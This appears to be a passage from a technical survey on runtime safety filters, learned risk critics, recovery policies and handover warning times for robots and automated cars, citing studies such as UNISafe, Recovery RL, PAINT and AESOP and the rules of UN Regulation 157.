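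A recursion that keeps the worst moment gives some protection against this, because it retains a peak in disagreement at the first unfamiliar step even when all later steps look familiar. It doesn't protect against errors that build up without a peak. Berger and colleagues found that after a familiar start, disagreement stayed low throughout even though the error grew.

### Stacked blocks and a Jenga tower

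In the block-pulling task described earlier, Seo and colleagues tested UNISafe from 1,000 random starting positions. They compared it with a filter that used the same reachability analysis but ignored novelty, and with a filter trained only on successful runs, which had to treat every failure as unfamiliar.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Steps overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
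| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Novelty only, trained on successes | 71% | 28% | 1% | 14% |
| Known failures and novelty | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

Having the filter avoid unfamiliar states as well as known failures cut failures by a third. Success rose by only four percentage points, close to the limit of what chance could produce with this many runs, while unfinished runs rose by seven points. Most of the runs that the filter saved from failure therefore probably timed out. The filter also overrode five times as many steps. This may be worthwhile if failures are irreversible and the robot can try again after a timeout.

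The third row of the table is encouraging for methods that learn only from safe behaviour, such as barrier functions. Without any examples of failure, the filter did about as well as one that accounted for known failures but not for novelty. A filter that used both kinds of information prevented clearly more failures than either of these.

The researchers also tested UNISafe on a real robot arm playing Jenga, a game in which players pull blocks from a tower and place them on top. The training data consisted of 480 successful runs, 90 failures and 150 runs of random movement without contact. When a person steered the arm, the filter let them tilt and pull blocks carefully but corrected erratic movements. The researchers then replayed the actions from 50 runs in which the tower had collapsed. The tower fell less often with UNISafe than with the filter that ignored novelty. Because the replays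 included no successful runs, they can't show how often the filter would interrupt one.

Seo and colleagues point out that a calibrated threshold doesn't guarantee that the robot avoids failure, because the learned value and fallback policy may be wrong. They also assume that the robot starts in a safe, familiar state and that nothing unexpected disturbs it or its cameras. The world model's predictions can be wrong even in familiar states. V is also an average over chance outcomes, so it can be good even when some of those outcomes are bad.

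### When the networks agree on a wrong prediction

In *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026), a simulated car enters a slippery zone where it moves 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. Disagreement within UNISafe's ensemble doesn't noticeably change, and the car hits an obstacle. A measure of novelty based on old data can't detect the change because the car's positions and steering commands are all familiar and only their effect is different.

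Cao and Bansal therefore compare each prediction with what the cameras then show. Recent errors determine the size of a region around the next predicted state, and the filter uses the lowest safety value in that region. After the first few surprising movements, the region grew, its lowest safety value fell, and the fallback policy steered the car away from the obstacle.

The paper describes its method as reactive because it responds to errors the model has already made. But the method also uses a forecast to decide whether to intervene, so it combines both kinds of trigger. It is cautious while it has few observations, but once the predictions have been accurate for a while, it can't anticipate the first error, and the evidence comes too late if that error is irreversible.

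They also compared the filters on a simulated arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. When they changed the time between steps or delayed the camera images, UNISafe had the fewest failures but often stalled because its disagreement score kept crossing the threshold and triggering the fallback policy. The filter based on observed errors had the highest success rate.

When a real robot arm threw a tomato into a bin, UNISafe prevented many failures caused by sudden jerks of the arm, because the movement was unfamiliar. But when the camera images were ten steps old, the filter based on observed errors saved at least twice as many failing runs as any rival filter, including UNISafe.

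### When the same action can end in different ways

*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) replaces the average over chance outcomes with the worst plausible one. Its method, LUCID, adds an opponent to the reachability analysis. For each action, the opponent picks the next state with the lowest safety value, and the fallback policy learns to choose the action whose worst case is safest.

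"Plausible" is hard to define, and an unrestricted opponent could make every action look fatal. Seo and Bajcsy require the opponent's predictions to stay within a calibrated distance of the world model's own and to lead to states that resemble the training data. Excluding unfamiliar states in this way limits how pessimistic the filter can be, whereas in UNISafe unfamiliar states make the filter more cautious.

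In a simulated test, a robot arm had to tilt one block so that another slid onto a third. The researchers varied the sliding block's mass, friction and bounciness without telling the robot. One task policy failed in 54% of runs both without a filter and with a filter that averaged over outcomes. With LUCID it failed in 19%, and its success rate rose from 44% to 73%. When the researchers no longer required the opponent's states to look familiar, the robot never completed the task.

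The drawback of this caution is clearer in another test, in which the researchers replayed the actions from 100 successful runs by a human operator under 20 different physical settings. With LUCID, 77 of the 100 action sequences avoided failure in every setting, compared with 10 without a filter. Failures fell from 47% to 11% of all replays, but successes rose only from 33% to 34%, and unfinished replays rose from 20% to 55%. On a real arm that had to slide a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate, LUCID reduced failures from 44% to 13%.

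### False alarms that come from the encoding

A filter can't distinguish two situations that have the same latent state. If an action is safe in one and dangerous in the other, the filter has to either accept the danger or refuse the safe action. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) use this tradeoff to derive a lower bound on needless refusals.

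They divide the latent states and actions into cells and consider a filter that makes one decision per cell. If a cell contains nine safe actions and one dangerous one, the filter must refuse all ten to stop the dangerous one. To accept none of the recorded dangers, the filter must therefore refuse at least the share of safe actions that lie in such mixed cells. This share depends on the size of the cells. A trained classifier can do better, because it can make different decisions within a cell, but it can't separate situations with identical latent states.

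Mootz and colleagues tested this with a simulated ball that had to roll through a maze past a block. An action counted as dangerous if the ball would hit something during the action or while braking afterwards. The block was visible only in the camera images, and the world model's encoder kept almost no information about it. The researchers made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one scene and dangerous in the other. The filter made the same decision for both scenes in every pair.

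They then trained a separate encoder only to recognize danger. With both filters set to accept about 2% of dangerous actions, the filter using the world model's encoder refused 30% of safe actions, while the one using the separate encoder refused 16%. In runs with a planner, the ball reached 72% of the reachable goals with the separate encoder, as many as with no filter, but only 39% with the world model's encoder. However, it hit walls in 6% of runs with the separate encoder, compared with 1% with the world model's. Adding the safety labels to the world model's own training hardly helped.

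These filters identified danger from labelled outcomes and didn't measure novelty. But UNISafe's ensemble also works with the world model's latent states, so it can't detect an unfamiliar object that the encoder leaves out.

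## Learned predictors of failure and recovery policies

A risk critic is a learned function that estimates the chance of a future failure directly from a state and a proposed action. It doesn't need a world model, which filters such as UNISafe use to work out whether the agent could still escape. When the estimate is high, most systems hand control to a recovery policy instead of asking a mentor. The recovery policy is a separate policy meant to bring the agent back to safety.

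### How a risk critic works

A risk critic learns from recorded steps. Each record contains a state, an action, the next state and a label c, which is 1 if the state violates a safety constraint (for example, because a robot has hit a wall) and 0 if it doesn't. The critic's estimates should satisfy

Q(s, a) = c + (1 − c) × γ × (the average of Q over the next state and action)

A violation scores 1, and later events add nothing to the score. With γ = 1, Q would be the probability that the agent ever violates the constraint if it takes action a and then follows its policy. This is also policy lookahead, but it predicts failure instead of novelty.

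In each state, the agent may take actions with Q at or below a threshold ε, and the system blocks the rest. As with novelty, discounting limits how early a block can come. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) used different settings for each task. Of these, γ = 0.85 and ε = 0.25 allow the earliest blocks, at most eight steps before a violation that is certain to happen. If the violation has only a 50% chance, the limit is four steps. Raising γ gives earlier blocks, but the researchers found that a very high γ raised the estimates almost everywhere, which made it hard to tell safe actions from unsafe ones.

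### Recovery RL step by step

Recovery RL, a method for robots that learn a task by trial and error, starts with examples of failure. To collect these in simulated navigation tasks, Thananjeyan and colleagues placed the agent at random positions and steered it into the nearest obstacle. In another task, where a gripper had to lift one block without toppling its neighbours, they guided the gripper towards the block and added random movements once it was close. This produced 20,000 recorded steps, of which 363 contained a violation.

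The critic and the recovery policy train on these records before the robot attempts the task. The recovery policy learns to choose actions that the critic scores as low-risk. In one version it is a network that outputs an action directly, and in another it plans with a learned model of the world.

The robot then starts to practise. At each step, a task policy, which optimises only for the task, proposes an action. If the critic's estimate for that action is above ε, the recovery policy chooses the action instead. The task policy regains control as soon as it proposes an action whose estimate is not above ε.

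All three components keep learning during practice. The critic learns from what the two policies do together, so its estimates account for later rescues. Suppose entering room D in the four-room building is a violation, some recorded runs include it, and γ = 0.85. Taking the chute in B scores 0.85², or 0.72, because nothing can stop the agent after that. Walking from A to B scores close to 0, because the recovery policy will take over if the agent proposes the chute. The agent is therefore blocked at the top of the chute, as with SOOPER.

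The task policy learns as if its own proposed action had caused whatever happened next, even when the recovery policy acted instead. Dangerous actions therefore seem to move the robot backwards, and the task policy gradually stops proposing them. Without this relabelling, the robot rarely completed the block task.

Thananjeyan and colleagues tested the method on six simulated tasks and on a da Vinci surgical robot, which had to steer past small obstacles using camera images. The method's ratio of successes to violations during learning was 2 to 20 times as high as the next best method's in simulation, and 3 times as high on the real robot. But this ratio exaggerates differences when violations are rare. The researchers added 1 to both counts to avoid dividing by zero, so if two agents each succeed 100 times, one with no violations scores five times as high as one with four.

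The robot did much worse in the block task when it wasn't first trained on the examples of failure. It needed only about 1,000 of the 20,000 recorded steps, but performance fell sharply with fewer.

The researchers also checked which policy was in control when violations happened. In the block task, the recovery policy had already taken over in at least 95% of cases. The critic had therefore detected the danger, but the recovery policy couldn't prevent the violation, perhaps because it took over too late. Thananjeyan and colleagues find this encouraging, since the robot could call a human supervisor at that point instead. But if the critic detected the danger too late for the recovery policy, it would probably be too late for a person as well. On the surgical robot, by contrast, the recovery policy wasn't in control during any of the violations, so the critic had missed them all.

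### Getting back, overestimating risk and admitting to being stuck

Recovery RL was one of several designs from this period. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) had already described agents trained to check whether they could return to their starting point. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) used a critic that deliberately overestimates risk. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) introduced PAINT, a method in which the agent learns to recognize when it is stuck.

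| Design | What it estimates | When it fires | What happens then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave No Trace | How well the agent could return to its start | Before an action that makes return doubtful | A reset policy takes the agent back |
| Conservative safety critic | Chance of failure, deliberately too high | Before an action that looks too risky | The agent picks a different action |
| PAINT | Whether the agent can still get back from its current state | After the agent enters a state that it judges irreversible | The agent asks a person to reset it |

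In Leave No Trace, the agent alternates between practising the task and practising a reset policy, which earns reward for returning to the starting conditions. The reset policy's expected reward therefore measures how well the agent can return. If success earns 1 and everything else earns 0, the expected reward is the probability of getting back. In most of the experiments with simulated robots, 20 networks estimated this expected reward, and the agent switched to the reset policy if the lowest estimate for a proposed action was below a threshold. It asked for a manual reset only after the reset policy had failed a set number of times.

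Eysenbach and colleagues found that raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 in a small grid world reduced these manual resets by 78% without slowing learning. A simulated arm that pushed a puck reached the same reward as an agent that was reset after every attempt, with half as many manual resets. A simulated runner on a cliff needed about a tenth as many and reached a higher final reward, partly because it spent less time stuck at the bottom.

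Allowing more attempts to return also saves resets, but it can waste time, because an agent that really is stuck learns nothing from further attempts. With four attempts instead of one, the puck-pushing arm needed 2.5 times fewer resets but earned up to 25% less reward.

The conservative critic is trained with the ordinary recursion plus a term that raises its risk estimates for actions the current policy would choose and lowers them for actions in the recorded data. It therefore probably overestimates the risk of actions that the policy favours but that rarely appear in the data. The agent draws up to 100 actions from its policy to find one with an estimated risk below the cutoff. If it finds none, it takes the action with the lowest estimate. It has no recovery policy and doesn't ask for help.

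The cutoff depends on how often the agent has failed recently:

cutoff = (1 − γ) × (permitted failure rate − recent failure rate)

With γ = 0.99, a permitted rate of 3% and a recent rate of 1%, the cutoff is 0.0002. If the recent rate is above 3%, the cutoff is negative and no action passes, so the agent takes the least risky action it can find.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested this on five simulated tasks, including a walking robot that mustn't fall. Failure rates during training were up to 50% lower than with earlier methods. One of those methods, adapted from Leave No Trace's ensemble, also reached almost zero failures, but later. The researchers also prove that total failures grow at most in proportion to the square root of the number of training steps if the permitted failure rate shrinks on a suitable schedule.

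In PAINT, by contrast, the agent learns to avoid irreversible states in advance but asks for help only when a classifier puts the chance that its current state is reversible below 50%. Training assigns irreversible states a lower value than any others, equal to what the agent would get if it received slightly less than the lowest possible reward at every step forever. This also lowers the value of actions that lead to them. In these experiments, "irreversible" means that the agent can't undo the situation but a person can, for example by picking up a mug from the floor. A request at this point would come too late if the mug had broken.

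The classifier needs labels from a person, but Xie and colleagues found a way to label a whole run with only a few. Once a run reaches an irreversible state, every later state is irreversible too. The person can therefore label the middle state, which settles one half of the run, and repeat this on the other half. A run of 25,000 steps needs about 15 labels. In a maze with trenches that the agent couldn't climb out of, about 3,260 labels covered 200,000 steps.

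Agents with PAINT asked for 80 resets while learning to move a mug and 124 while learning to insert a peg, or about one every 25,000 steps. Leave No Trace needed many more. The comparison isn't quite even, because PAINT used about 1,000 labels on the mug task and 2,100 on the peg task, while Leave No Trace uses none. The researchers also tested a method that estimates reversibility without labels, by learning to predict which of two states comes first. If the agent often sees a mug on the table and then on the floor, but never the other way round, dropping it is probably irreversible. This method also needed more resets than PAINT.

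### Failures that the critic has never seen

All these estimates depend on examples of failures or of attempts to recover. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that their agent can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state or a similar one and needed a manual reset. This is a serious problem when errors are irreversible, because the agent may have no chance to apply what it learns from the first one.

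In the four rooms, a critic can be very misleading. No run has entered D, and every run that took the chute ended in C without a violation. If the engineer treats arrival in C as the end of a run, the critic learns that the chute has zero risk. It can be very confident in this estimate, because the data contain many uses of the chute and no bad outcomes.

In a less extreme case, the critic's estimate may be only a guess. A risk estimate of 0.3 could come from 300 failures in 1,000 similar attempts, or from a network extrapolating to a state unlike any in its training data. The number alone doesn't show which, although a mentor would be much more useful in the second case.

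Shithil and Liu measured how much worse a critic's predictions get when conditions change. They tested critics on two simulated tasks and on a real robot arm plugging in a USB connector. The changes included unfamiliar objects in view and different cable layouts. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failing runs the critic flagged and the share of successful runs it did not flag. Random guessing would score 0.5.

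| Task | Conditions | Standard critic | Ensemble | SEVI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulling out a block | Familiar | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| | Changed | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Putting a nut on a peg | Familiar | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| | Changed | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Plugging in a USB connector | Familiar | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| | Changed | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.74 |

The standard critic did little better than chance in the changed USB task, and no better in the nut task even under familiar conditions. SEVI, Shithil and Liu's own method, did best throughout, but its accuracy also fell, by 0.10 to 0.13, when conditions changed. These were moderate changes to known tasks, so accuracy could fall further in an entirely new situation.

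### What the remedies cost

Pessimistic training is one remedy, but the conservative critic's extra term directly raises failure estimates only for unfamiliar actions in states that the data already contain. Even with the permitted failure rate set to zero, Bharadhwaj and colleagues saw quite a few failures early in training, because the critic was inaccurate at first. The average failure rate dropped below the permitted level after about 500 episodes. A stricter limit reduced failures but slowed learning.

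Pessimism can also outlast its justification, because the agent collects no data on actions it never takes.

How much an ensemble limits exploration depends on how the agent combines the networks' estimates of whether it can return. Eysenbach and colleagues compared three rules, under which the agent turned back when any estimate was too low, when the average was too low, or when all of them were too low. In the grid world, the agent explored efficiently only under the last rule. Under the other two, with a high threshold, it turned back so often that it never solved the task. In the simulated robot tasks, the choice of rule made little difference. Having an ensemble mattered more there, since an agent with a single network failed to learn the puck task and still needed many manual resets.

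The most direct remedy is to add a separate check for novelty or uncertainty alongside the critic. ThriftyDAgger, a 2021 method for learning from a human teacher, combined novelty with predicted risk. In SEVI, a single network outputs a risk estimate and three numbers that describe how much evidence supports it. Training penalizes outputs that indicate strong evidence when the risk estimate is far off. The recovery policy takes over if either the risk or the uncertainty is too high. When Shithil and Liu trained the critic on more runs from one region where the USB task often failed, the critic's uncertainty there fell, as intended.

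Across the three tasks, using both checks led to 24% fewer unsafe events during training than using the risk check alone, and 31% fewer than using the uncertainty check alone. The benefit was largest on the real robot. Over three hours of practice, the robot averaged 15 unsafe events with both checks, compared with 32 with the risk check alone, and its final success rate was 83% instead of 66%.

In the changed USB task, SEVI flagged 9% of successful runs, compared with 36% for the version that used risk alone. SEVI's uncertainty check can't explain the lower rate, because at a fixed risk threshold, a second reason to intervene can only add alarms. The two versions must have differed in some other way, most likely in their thresholds, so the comparison doesn't show how many false alarms the check adds. SEVI still missed 43% of the failing runs.

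Shithil and Liu argue that a single network is better suited to real-time control than an ensemble. On the real robot, the single network took 2.6 milliseconds per check and the ensemble took 8.2. Both were fast enough, since the robot chose only ten actions per second.

A needless call for help interrupts a person, whereas a needless handover to a recovery policy causes a short detour. In the maze, PAINT's classifier labelled every region off the route to the goal as irreversible, even places the agent could easily have returned from. These labels helped the agent because it had no reason to enter those regions. But if its next task had been in one of them, it would have asked for help as soon as it arrived.

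PAINT can also make the opposite mistake. Xie and colleagues warn that if irreversible states first appear late in training, the classifier may label them reversible. The agent then stays stuck for a long time without asking for help.

### Recovery in systems from 2026

Some recent systems do not use a learned critic. In *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026), the recovery policy takes over whenever the robot leaves a region the designer specified. The region is defined by how far the robot's height and tilt are from its normal upright pose, and it grows as training progresses. The robot leaves the region much more often than it would fall, so many handovers are unnecessary, but each does little harm.

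On three simulated walking and running robots, SafeExplorer had 21 to 255 times fewer falls during training than a standard learning algorithm, and equal or higher rewards. These results depend on already having a working recovery policy, and the quality of that policy made a large difference. On a four-legged robot with a weak recovery policy, 8.7% of recovery attempts ended in a fall, more than 40 times the rate on the easiest robot.

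A fixed region doesn't depend on data, so it can't be wrong about an unfamiliar state in the way a critic can. However, the designer has to know in advance which measurements indicate danger. Height and tilt work well for falls, but a similar rule for a robot that handles cables would be much harder to write.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) keep the critic but train it to predict whether a four-legged robot will avoid failure over a fixed number of coming steps, instead of using a gradual discount. They combine an ensemble's predictions by giving weight to the worst ones. In simulation, this reduced serious failures when they disturbed the robot or changed the terrain.

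Many new systems add failure prediction to general-purpose robot policies, which turn camera images and written instructions into movements. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) uses recordings of successful and failed runs to train a detector that recognizes failure in images. A second network predicts how the scene will look to the detector after the proposed actions, so the system can respond to both present and future risk. *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026) pairs a failure predictor with a recovery controller and leaves the robot's original policy unchanged.

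These systems and their recovery policies still depend on known failures. SEVI hands control to its recovery policy when the critic lacks evidence, but that policy was trained on 150 to 200 human demonstrations that began close to known kinds of failure. In an unfamiliar state, the recovery policy may be as unreliable as the critic, and stopping or asking a person would be better.

In *ReCoVLA* (2026), a model that interprets images and text identifies what kind of failure has occurred, and the robot then uses a recovery policy trained for that kind. If the failure matches none of the kinds from training, the robot continues with its original policy instead of stopping or asking for help.

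## How much warning a stop or a handover needs

In an unfamiliar state, stopping or asking a person for help is often better than trusting a recovery policy, but both take time. An alarm that gives a robot arm enough time to stop may come too late for a person to take over a car. So whether a reactive trigger fires early enough depends on what the agent can still do after the alarm.

### The warning-time condition

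The warning time is the time between an alarm and the point of no return. It has to be longer than the response takes. For a handover, this is the time the mentor needs to notice the alarm, understand the situation and take control. For an agent that stops by itself, it is the short delay before it starts to brake. Slow detection uses up some of the available time before the alarm even sounds, so the full condition is

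time from the first visible sign to the point of no return > detection time + response time

A moving agent's point of no return is the last point from which it can still stop safely, so it already accounts for the time needed to stop.

Suppose a self-driving car travels at 30 m/s (108 km/h) and brakes at 4 m/s². Its braking distance is 30²/(2 × 4), or 112.5 m. If an unfamiliar obstacle first becomes visible at 150 m, the car must start braking within 37.5 m, or 1.25 seconds. A computer may well react in that time. If the car instead starts a 10-second handover to a driver, it would hit the obstacle halfway through. The car travels 300 m during a handover of that length, and the driver then needs another 112.5 m to brake.

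At constant speed, the car would reach the obstacle in 5 seconds, and braking to a standstill takes 7.5 seconds. The car can still stop before the obstacle because it covers less ground as it slows down, so comparing only these two times would give the wrong answer.

| Speed | Distance to brake | Distance for a 10-second handover, then braking | Time left to start braking if the obstacle is visible at 150 m |
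|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 12.5 m | 112.5 m | 13.75 s |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 50 m | 250 m | 5 s |
| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 112.5 m | 412.5 m | 1.25 s |
| 36.1 m/s (130 km/h) | 163 m | 524 m | Already too late |

At 30 m/s, a handover trigger has to fire at least 412.5 m before the obstacle. If the cameras have a range of only 150 m, the system needs some other source of information, such as a map or a report from another car. This problem doesn't arise in the theorems about asking in the current state, because they assume that the mentor answers before anything changes.

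### Stopping can be the dangerous action

Stopping can itself be dangerous. A car that stops in a motorway lane may avoid a hazard ahead but could be hit by the lorry behind it. A robot arm that cuts its motors can drop its load, and one that freezes can hold a pan over a flame. A drone that loses its vision still needs somewhere to land.

To stop safely, an agent must reach a state where it can stay without causing harm for as long as the mentor needs. This may take longer than slowing down. A car that has to cross two lanes to reach the hard shoulder needs more road than one that brakes in its lane, so its point of no return comes earlier.

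False alarms also matter more when stopping is dangerous. A needless stop wastes a minute on an empty factory floor, but in a motorway lane it endangers a vehicle that would otherwise have finished its trip safely.

### Planned and unplanned events on the motorway

Lawmakers have had to settle these questions for cars. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake without the driver's input at up to 130 km/h. They may operate only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The driver acts as the mentor, and the system's request that they take over is called a transition demand.

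The timing of the demand depends on whether the system knows about the event in advance. A planned event is one it knows about, such as the exit where the car will leave the motorway. The trigger is then anticipatory, so the demand must come early enough for the car to stop before the event even if the driver never responds. If a car travelling at 30 m/s keeps its speed for 10 seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s², the demand must come at least 412.5 m before the exit. At 130 km/h, the minimum distance is 524 m.

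Unplanned events include roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings and a load falling off a lorry. The system must issue the demand as soon as it detects such an event. There is no minimum warning time, because these events can appear at any distance.

A late demand is acceptable because the system keeps driving during the handover. It must be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle or before a blocked lane at any speed at which it operates. If braking at less than 5 m/s² can't prevent a collision, the system has to brake harder or swerve. In the example with the obstacle at 150 m, the car would brake by itself while still alerting the driver.

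The system must escalate its takeover demand within 4 seconds. If the driver still doesn't respond, it starts a minimum risk manoeuvre, which stops the car with its hazard lights on. The system must wait at least 10 seconds after the demand before starting the manoeuvre, except after a severe failure, when it can start at once. The 10 seconds are a legal minimum and don't measure how long drivers take to respond. A driver who needs 15 seconds can still take over while the car is slowing.

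During the manoeuvre the system should aim to brake no harder than 4 m/s². It must choose the stopping place that reduces the risk most, such as the hard shoulder, and change lanes to get there if that is safe. Otherwise it stops in its own lane. Only systems that can change lanes during this manoeuvre may operate above 60 km/h.

The system also has to check that there is someone to ask. It must treat the driver as unavailable unless it has detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or deliberate head movements, in the last 30 seconds. Once it judges the driver unavailable, it gives a warning for up to 15 seconds before issuing a transition demand. If a driver passes out and the check takes 30 seconds, the warning 15 and the transition demand 10, a car travelling at a steady 30 m/s has to drive itself safely for almost 1.8 km, with no one to ask for help, before it comes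 to rest.

These figures come from the version in force since January 2023. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) lists amendments up to June 2025, and none of the summaries mentions a change to the handover or braking figures. A broader regulation for automated driving systems may soon apply to some of the same cars. The United Nations (2026) circulated the draft in July, and it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties to the agreement object within six months. Under a proposal listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026), Regulation 157 would not apply to lane keeping systems approved under the new rules.

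### Slowing down as uncertainty grows

An agent can also gain warning time by slowing down, without predicting any further ahead. In the driving example, halving the speed to 15 m/s cuts the braking distance to 28 m and gives the car 8.1 seconds to start braking instead of 1.25. The gain is large because the braking distance falls with the square of the speed and the car takes longer to cover the remaining road.

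Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, built this into a robot that learns to avoid obstacles by sometimes hitting them. An ensemble of neural networks receives a camera image and a planned sequence of movements. Each network outputs a score f, which a standard S-shaped function L converts into a probability of collision. The robot uses the cautious estimate

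L(average of f + λ × standard deviation of f)

where λ sets how strongly uncertainty counts. It then multiplies this estimate by the square of its speed to get the cost of a possible collision, and weighs this cost against progress on its task.

For example, an average score of −3 corresponds to a 5% chance of collision. If the networks disagree with a standard deviation of 2 and λ is 1, the cautious estimate rises to 27%. To keep the expected collision cost the same, the robot would have to cut its speed by more than half. The robot slows gradually as its uncertainty grows, so nobody has to choose a threshold for an alarm.

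In a simulation with a drone and a single obstacle, this reduced the speed of collisions during training. To check whether the drone was simply flying more slowly everywhere, Kahn and colleagues replaced the uncertainty term with a constant. Small constants hurt the drone's performance without making it safer, and a large one made it safer but much worse at its task. The uncertainty estimates were therefore useful for deciding where to slow down.

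The results on real robots were more modest. A drone had far fewer crashes, especially fast ones, but took longer to approach its target speed. A small remote-controlled car had 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 m/s and drove about as fast as it did without the uncertainty term. But the researchers ran the car experiment only twice with each setting, and with either method, almost a third of the final runs still ended in a collision.

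Slowing down helps only if slow mistakes are much less harmful than fast ones. Bumping into a wall is much less harmful at low speed, but walking slowly into the chute in room B is no better than running into it. The method also depends on the uncertainty estimate. Kahn and colleagues warn that the robot may crash catastrophically if the estimate is too low, and may stay slow forever if it is too high.

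### Keeping a way out

Another approach is to act only in ways that keep a fallback plan available. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, designed this for robots whose vision may suddenly fail. In model predictive control (MPC), a robot plans a short distance ahead, carries out the first action and then plans again.

The engineer defines a recovery set, which contains states where the robot can stay safe without its vision. For a drone, this could be all the states in which it has landed in a field. At each step the robot makes two plans. One pursues the task, and the other is a fallback that leads to the recovery set using only the sensors that still work when vision fails. Both plans must begin with the same action, so that if an alarm sounds at the next step, the robot can still follow the rest of the fallback plan.

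This lets a reactive trigger act early enough. The robot still looks ahead, but it only has to predict whether its fallback would work, not when or where something unfamiliar will happen. In the four rooms, with A and B as the recovery set, the agent would never take the chute, since no plan leads back from C.

In one simulation, a drone had to cross a road on which it must not land. It slowed down and kept a landing site on the near side within reach until it had found a plan for landing on the far side, then crossed. Another drone, with an equally fast trigger, looked for a fallback only after its vision had failed. By then no safe plan was left, and it had to land on the road.

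Both drones had a perfect alarm. When the alarm is imperfect, Sinha and colleagues calibrate its threshold on runs in which the vision system made a serious error. This limits missed alarms, whereas the calibration methods described earlier limit false alarms and need only good runs. To limit missed alarms to 10%, the engineer needs at least ten runs with a serious error. The guarantee weakens if conditions later change.

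The researchers tested the complete system on a simulated aircraft taxiing down a runway. The vision network had been trained on 40,000 images taken on clear mornings, but the test runs could include rain, snow or darkness. The fallback was to brake to a stop. They calibrated the alarm on 100 runs and tested it on 900. With a missed-alarm limit of 10%, the aircraft never left the runway.

More than 80% of the runs that the alarm stopped would otherwise have ended in failure. The other stops mostly followed real vision errors that would have done no harm. The alarm almost never went off without a serious vision error, even with a stricter limit of 5%. The aircraft couldn't resume taxiing after an alarm, and the simulation counted every stopped aircraft as safe, which it wouldn't be on a busy runway.

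### A fast alarm and a slow judge

A robot that commits to its fallback after every alarm will often abandon its task needlessly. AESOP, the system Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024) present in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, adds a second stage that decides whether the unfamiliar thing is dangerous.

The first stage reacts to novelty. A small language model converts a description of the scene into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. If the embedding differs too much from those of earlier, normal scenes, the system raises an alarm. A larger language model then judges whether the robot should carry on or use one of its fallbacks, such as landing in a field or a car park.

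The judge needs time to answer, so the robot plans a route to each fallback, and all these routes must share a first part that lasts at least as long as the judge could take. After an alarm the robot follows the shared part, and every fallback that was available at the alarm is still within reach when the answer arrives. In practice this usually makes the robot slow down, although nobody programmed it to.

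The researchers tested this in 500 simulated drone deliveries, measuring how often the drone reached the fallback that the language model had chosen.

| Planning method | Reached the chosen fallback |
|---|---|
| Plans a fallback only after detecting danger | 15% |
| Keeps a fallback available but ignores the judge's delay | 23% |
| AESOP | 100% |

The second method, from 2023, was designed for a robot that begins its fallback immediately. A short delay made it fail in most runs.

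The two stages are necessary because of the delays on real hardware. On a drone's onboard computer, recognizing objects and computing the embedding took about 0.05 seconds. Step-by-step reasoning, using models reached over the internet, took an average of 3.1 seconds with GPT-3.5 and 18.9 seconds with GPT-4.

Even 3.1 seconds would be too long for the car at 30 m/s if it kept its speed while waiting, because it would travel 93 m and have only 57 m left to brake. But if it starts braking at 4 m/s² as soon as the alarm sounds, after 3.1 seconds it has slowed to 17.6 m/s. It then has 76 m left and needs only 39 m to stop. If the judge classifies the object as a harmless plastic bag, the car can speed up again.

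This makes false alarms much less disruptive. In a test with a real drone, an unfamiliar keyboard on the ground set off the alarm, and the language model correctly let the drone land as planned. When another drone was occupying the landing site, the drone went to an alternative site, and when both sites were occupied, it hovered in a holding zone. A place to hover is especially useful with a human mentor, who may need minutes rather than seconds to respond, but the drone can wait there only as long as its battery lasts.

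Despite the 100% in the table, the language model can make mistakes. In a separate test on written descriptions of unusual flights, GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning recognized 89% of the dangerous situations and wrongly called for a fallback in 10% of the harmless ones. For GPT-3.5, which answered about six times faster, the figures were 82% and 28%. A more accurate model may therefore require the robot to keep its fallback options available for longer, and so to move more slowly.

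The first stage can also raise too many false alarms. In simulated driving, a version that compared camera images directly flagged 5% of normal scenes when its stored examples included the same routes. When Sinha and colleagues removed those routes from the examples, it flagged 57%. Each alarm might delay the car by only a few seconds, but a car that slowed down at more than half of ordinary scenes would not be very useful.

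### When a reactive trigger is still too late

Keeping a fallback available protects the agent only against dangers that leave the fallback intact. If an obstacle suddenly appears 40 m ahead of a car at 30 m/s, the car must brake at more than 11 m/s² to stop in time, which most cars can't do. A field that looked like a safe landing site may turn out to be full of people. The fallback also depends on an accurate model of the robot's own movements, and that model may be wrong in an unfamiliar situation, such as on ice.

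The method can also block useful actions. If a road is too wide for the drone to keep a landing site within reach all the way across, the drone will never cross, even if crossing would almost certainly go well. It then makes sense to ask the mentor before setting out. The planner's failure to find a fallback plan for the route can serve as the anticipatory trigger. Unlike a forecast of novelty, this trigger would fire on a familiar road if there were nowhere to land.

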